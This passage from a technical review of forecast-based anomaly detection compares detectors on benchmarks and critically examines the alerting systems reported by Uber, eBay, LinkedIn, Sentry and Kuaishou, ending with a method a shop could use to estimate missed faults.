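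W1-ACAS beat Sub-PCA on five of the seven datasets but lost to MOMENT on five. On NAB, the dataset closest to business metrics, both forecast-based detectors scored about half as much as Sub-PCA and MOMENT. The scores of W1-ACAS and a plain Gaussian band differed greatly only on Yahoo.

The comparison favours the other detectors in some ways. The IBM team scaled the data for Sub-PCA and MOMENT using the whole series, including values that would not yet be available to a live system. A forecast-based detector can work without those later values, so it can give a shop an answer the same night. MOMENT's training collection also includes anomaly detection datasets, so it may contain some of the test series.

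Two studies from October 2026 use the forecast errors of pretrained models as a baseline for new anomaly detectors. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) does this with six forecasting models. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) includes the one-step errors of the Chronos model among its baselines on TAB, a benchmark with 816 single series and 214 sets of related series. In that study, a language model writes many small detection programs, and the researchers choose one by its score on artificial data. This is fairer than choosing thresholds with the test labels, and a business could do the same.

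### Uber, eBay and LinkedIn

Companies' accounts describe real business metrics but contain few numbers. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) gives the most detail on the prediction interval. A neural network forecasts the next day's trips in a city from the previous 28 days. The software repeats the forecast a few hundred times, each time with a random 5% of the network's units switched off, and calculates the variance of the results. It adds this to the variance of the errors on held-out data and sets the interval at the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum.

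In eight North American cities, 95% prediction intervals that used only the variation from the forecasting part of the network covered 78.2% of days. Switching off units in the part that reads the history as well raised coverage to 90.6%, and adding the forecast errors on held-out data raised it to 95.2%.

Coverage differed greatly between the cities in that average. It was 90.5% in Chicago and 99.2% in Boston. The published percentages fit a test period of 263 days, which means 25 breaches in Chicago and 2 in Boston. A correctly calibrated band would average 13. Kupiec's test rejects both bands. At these rates, Chicago would have about 35 false alarms a year and Boston about 3.

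Uber's earlier model gave no measure of uncertainty and raised many false alarms on holidays, when its forecasts were least reliable. The new system estimates a larger standard deviation on holidays, especially New Year's Eve, which widens the prediction interval.

Uber tested the detector on 100 metrics, 17 of which had real anomalies. It caught all 17 and raised 4 false alerts, for a precision of 81%. The 4 false alerts came from 83 normal metrics, a rate of 4.8%, which is about what a 95% band should produce. If only 1% of metrics had anomalies, the same detector would have a precision of about 17%. Across all of Uber's metrics, precision was 4% better than with the previous method, but Zhu and Laptev don't report the precision itself. A million metrics with 95% bands would produce about 50,000 false alerts at every check, so Uber must also have needed a way to filter them.

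Zhang and colleagues describe such a filter at eBay, which monitored several million series a day. The software separates each series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, using medians to limit the influence of past outliers. It sets the limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which puts them 10 SDs from the forecast for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. For the shop, that is ±4,000 orders, a band that would catch a complete outage but almost never a 10% loss.

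A second stage chooses which anomalies to send:

- It ranks them by the size of the deviation, the priority that users gave the metric, and how narrow a segment the series covers.
- It drops an anomaly if its series has a correlation of 0.9 or more with one that ranks higher.
- It sends each user at most ten alerts a day.
- It applies rules that users asked for, such as waiting until a metric has been outside the band for several days.

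| System | Weeks | Alerts | Valid alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 10 | 164 | 67 | 41% |
| Both stages | 9 | 118 | 106 | 90% |

Analysts counted an alert as valid if it pointed to a useful, actionable problem. With normal errors, a 10 SD band would give no false alarms, even on millions of series. The 97 invalid alerts in the first period must therefore have come from heavy tails, changes in the series, or real movements that nobody needed to act on, and a higher nominal level would not have removed them.

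The gain in precision is probably real but hard to measure from these figures. Valid alerts rose from 6.7 to 11.8 a week. A filter can't create valid alerts, so the two periods must have differed in some other way, such as the number of faults or how analysts judged alerts.

eBay also published a rare figure for misses. On two months of labelled data, the first stage found 73% of the anomalies, against 59% and 65% with two standard ways of separating the trend and seasonal pattern. These percentages fit a total of only 37 anomalies, of which the three methods found 27, 22 and 24, so the lead is within what chance could produce.

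LinkedIn's system is the closest to the shop's. *Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecasting library that LinkedIn used for advertising revenue, sign-ups and bookings. One model forecasts the metric from its trend, seasonal patterns, holidays and recent values. A separate model sets the band from past errors, grouped by features such as the weekday. The default needs only about 20 errors per group, which is enough to fit a bell curve but far too few to set a 99% band by ranking them.

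The finance team wanted next-day revenue forecasts with an average error below 2%, and the forecasts met that requirement in LinkedIn's internal tests. For the shop, an average error of 2% would mean an SD of about 250 orders instead of 400. A calibrated 99% band would then catch 92% of faults that remove 1,000 orders, instead of 47%. Hosseini and colleagues report faster detection with higher precision and recall, and show anomalies that the previous week-over-week rule had missed. They don't report the bands' coverage or the number of alerts.

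### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Newer reports from companies mostly describe software monitoring, often with systems that combine a forecast with another method. In *Robust Time Series Monitoring*, an undated post from the software-monitoring company Sentry, Senthamarai and Seth describe a system that uses Prophet forecasts and Matrix Profile. Matrix Profile compares each stretch of a series with its most similar stretch elsewhere and flags those without a close match. The system sends an alert if both methods find an anomaly or if one does so with high confidence.

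Sentry's engineers tried a standard academic archive, but it hardly covered their kind of data, so they built their own test set from real and artificial series. One brief spike could cause alerts for 50 hours because the detector used a 50-hour window and the spike stayed inside it for that long. They fixed this by smoothing the results and using the Prophet forecast to decide when the metric had recovered. Their post shows two successful detections but gives no rate of false alarms or misses.

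Mou and colleagues describe a detector for Kuaishou's computing clusters that doesn't forecast. They insert artificial anomalies into past data and train a neural network to recognise them. To test it, engineers caused faults such as memory leaks on real machines. Precision was 80%, and a revised version of the point-adjusted F1 was 0.79. However, 37% of the test points were anomalous, so flagging every point would have given a precision of 37%. Mou and colleagues report that the detector reduced false alarms in production but give no count. The alert figures from Kuaishou's online store, described earlier, are more informative because they include the share of alerts that engineers could use.

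None of these companies reports how many faults its live system missed. Misses are harder to count than false alarms, and a company has little reason to publish them.

The shop can estimate how often it misses faults by applying Kuaishou's idea to past data. It can take 200 normal days from its backtest, subtract 1,000 orders from each, and count how many of the altered days fall outside the band. With a calibrated 99% band, the share should be about 47%, give or take 7 percentage points. A share of 20% would mean that the band is too wide or that the forecast errors are larger than the shop believed. Repeating the test with a week-long fault, with the forecast and band updating each night, would also show how quickly the system starts to treat the fault as normal.
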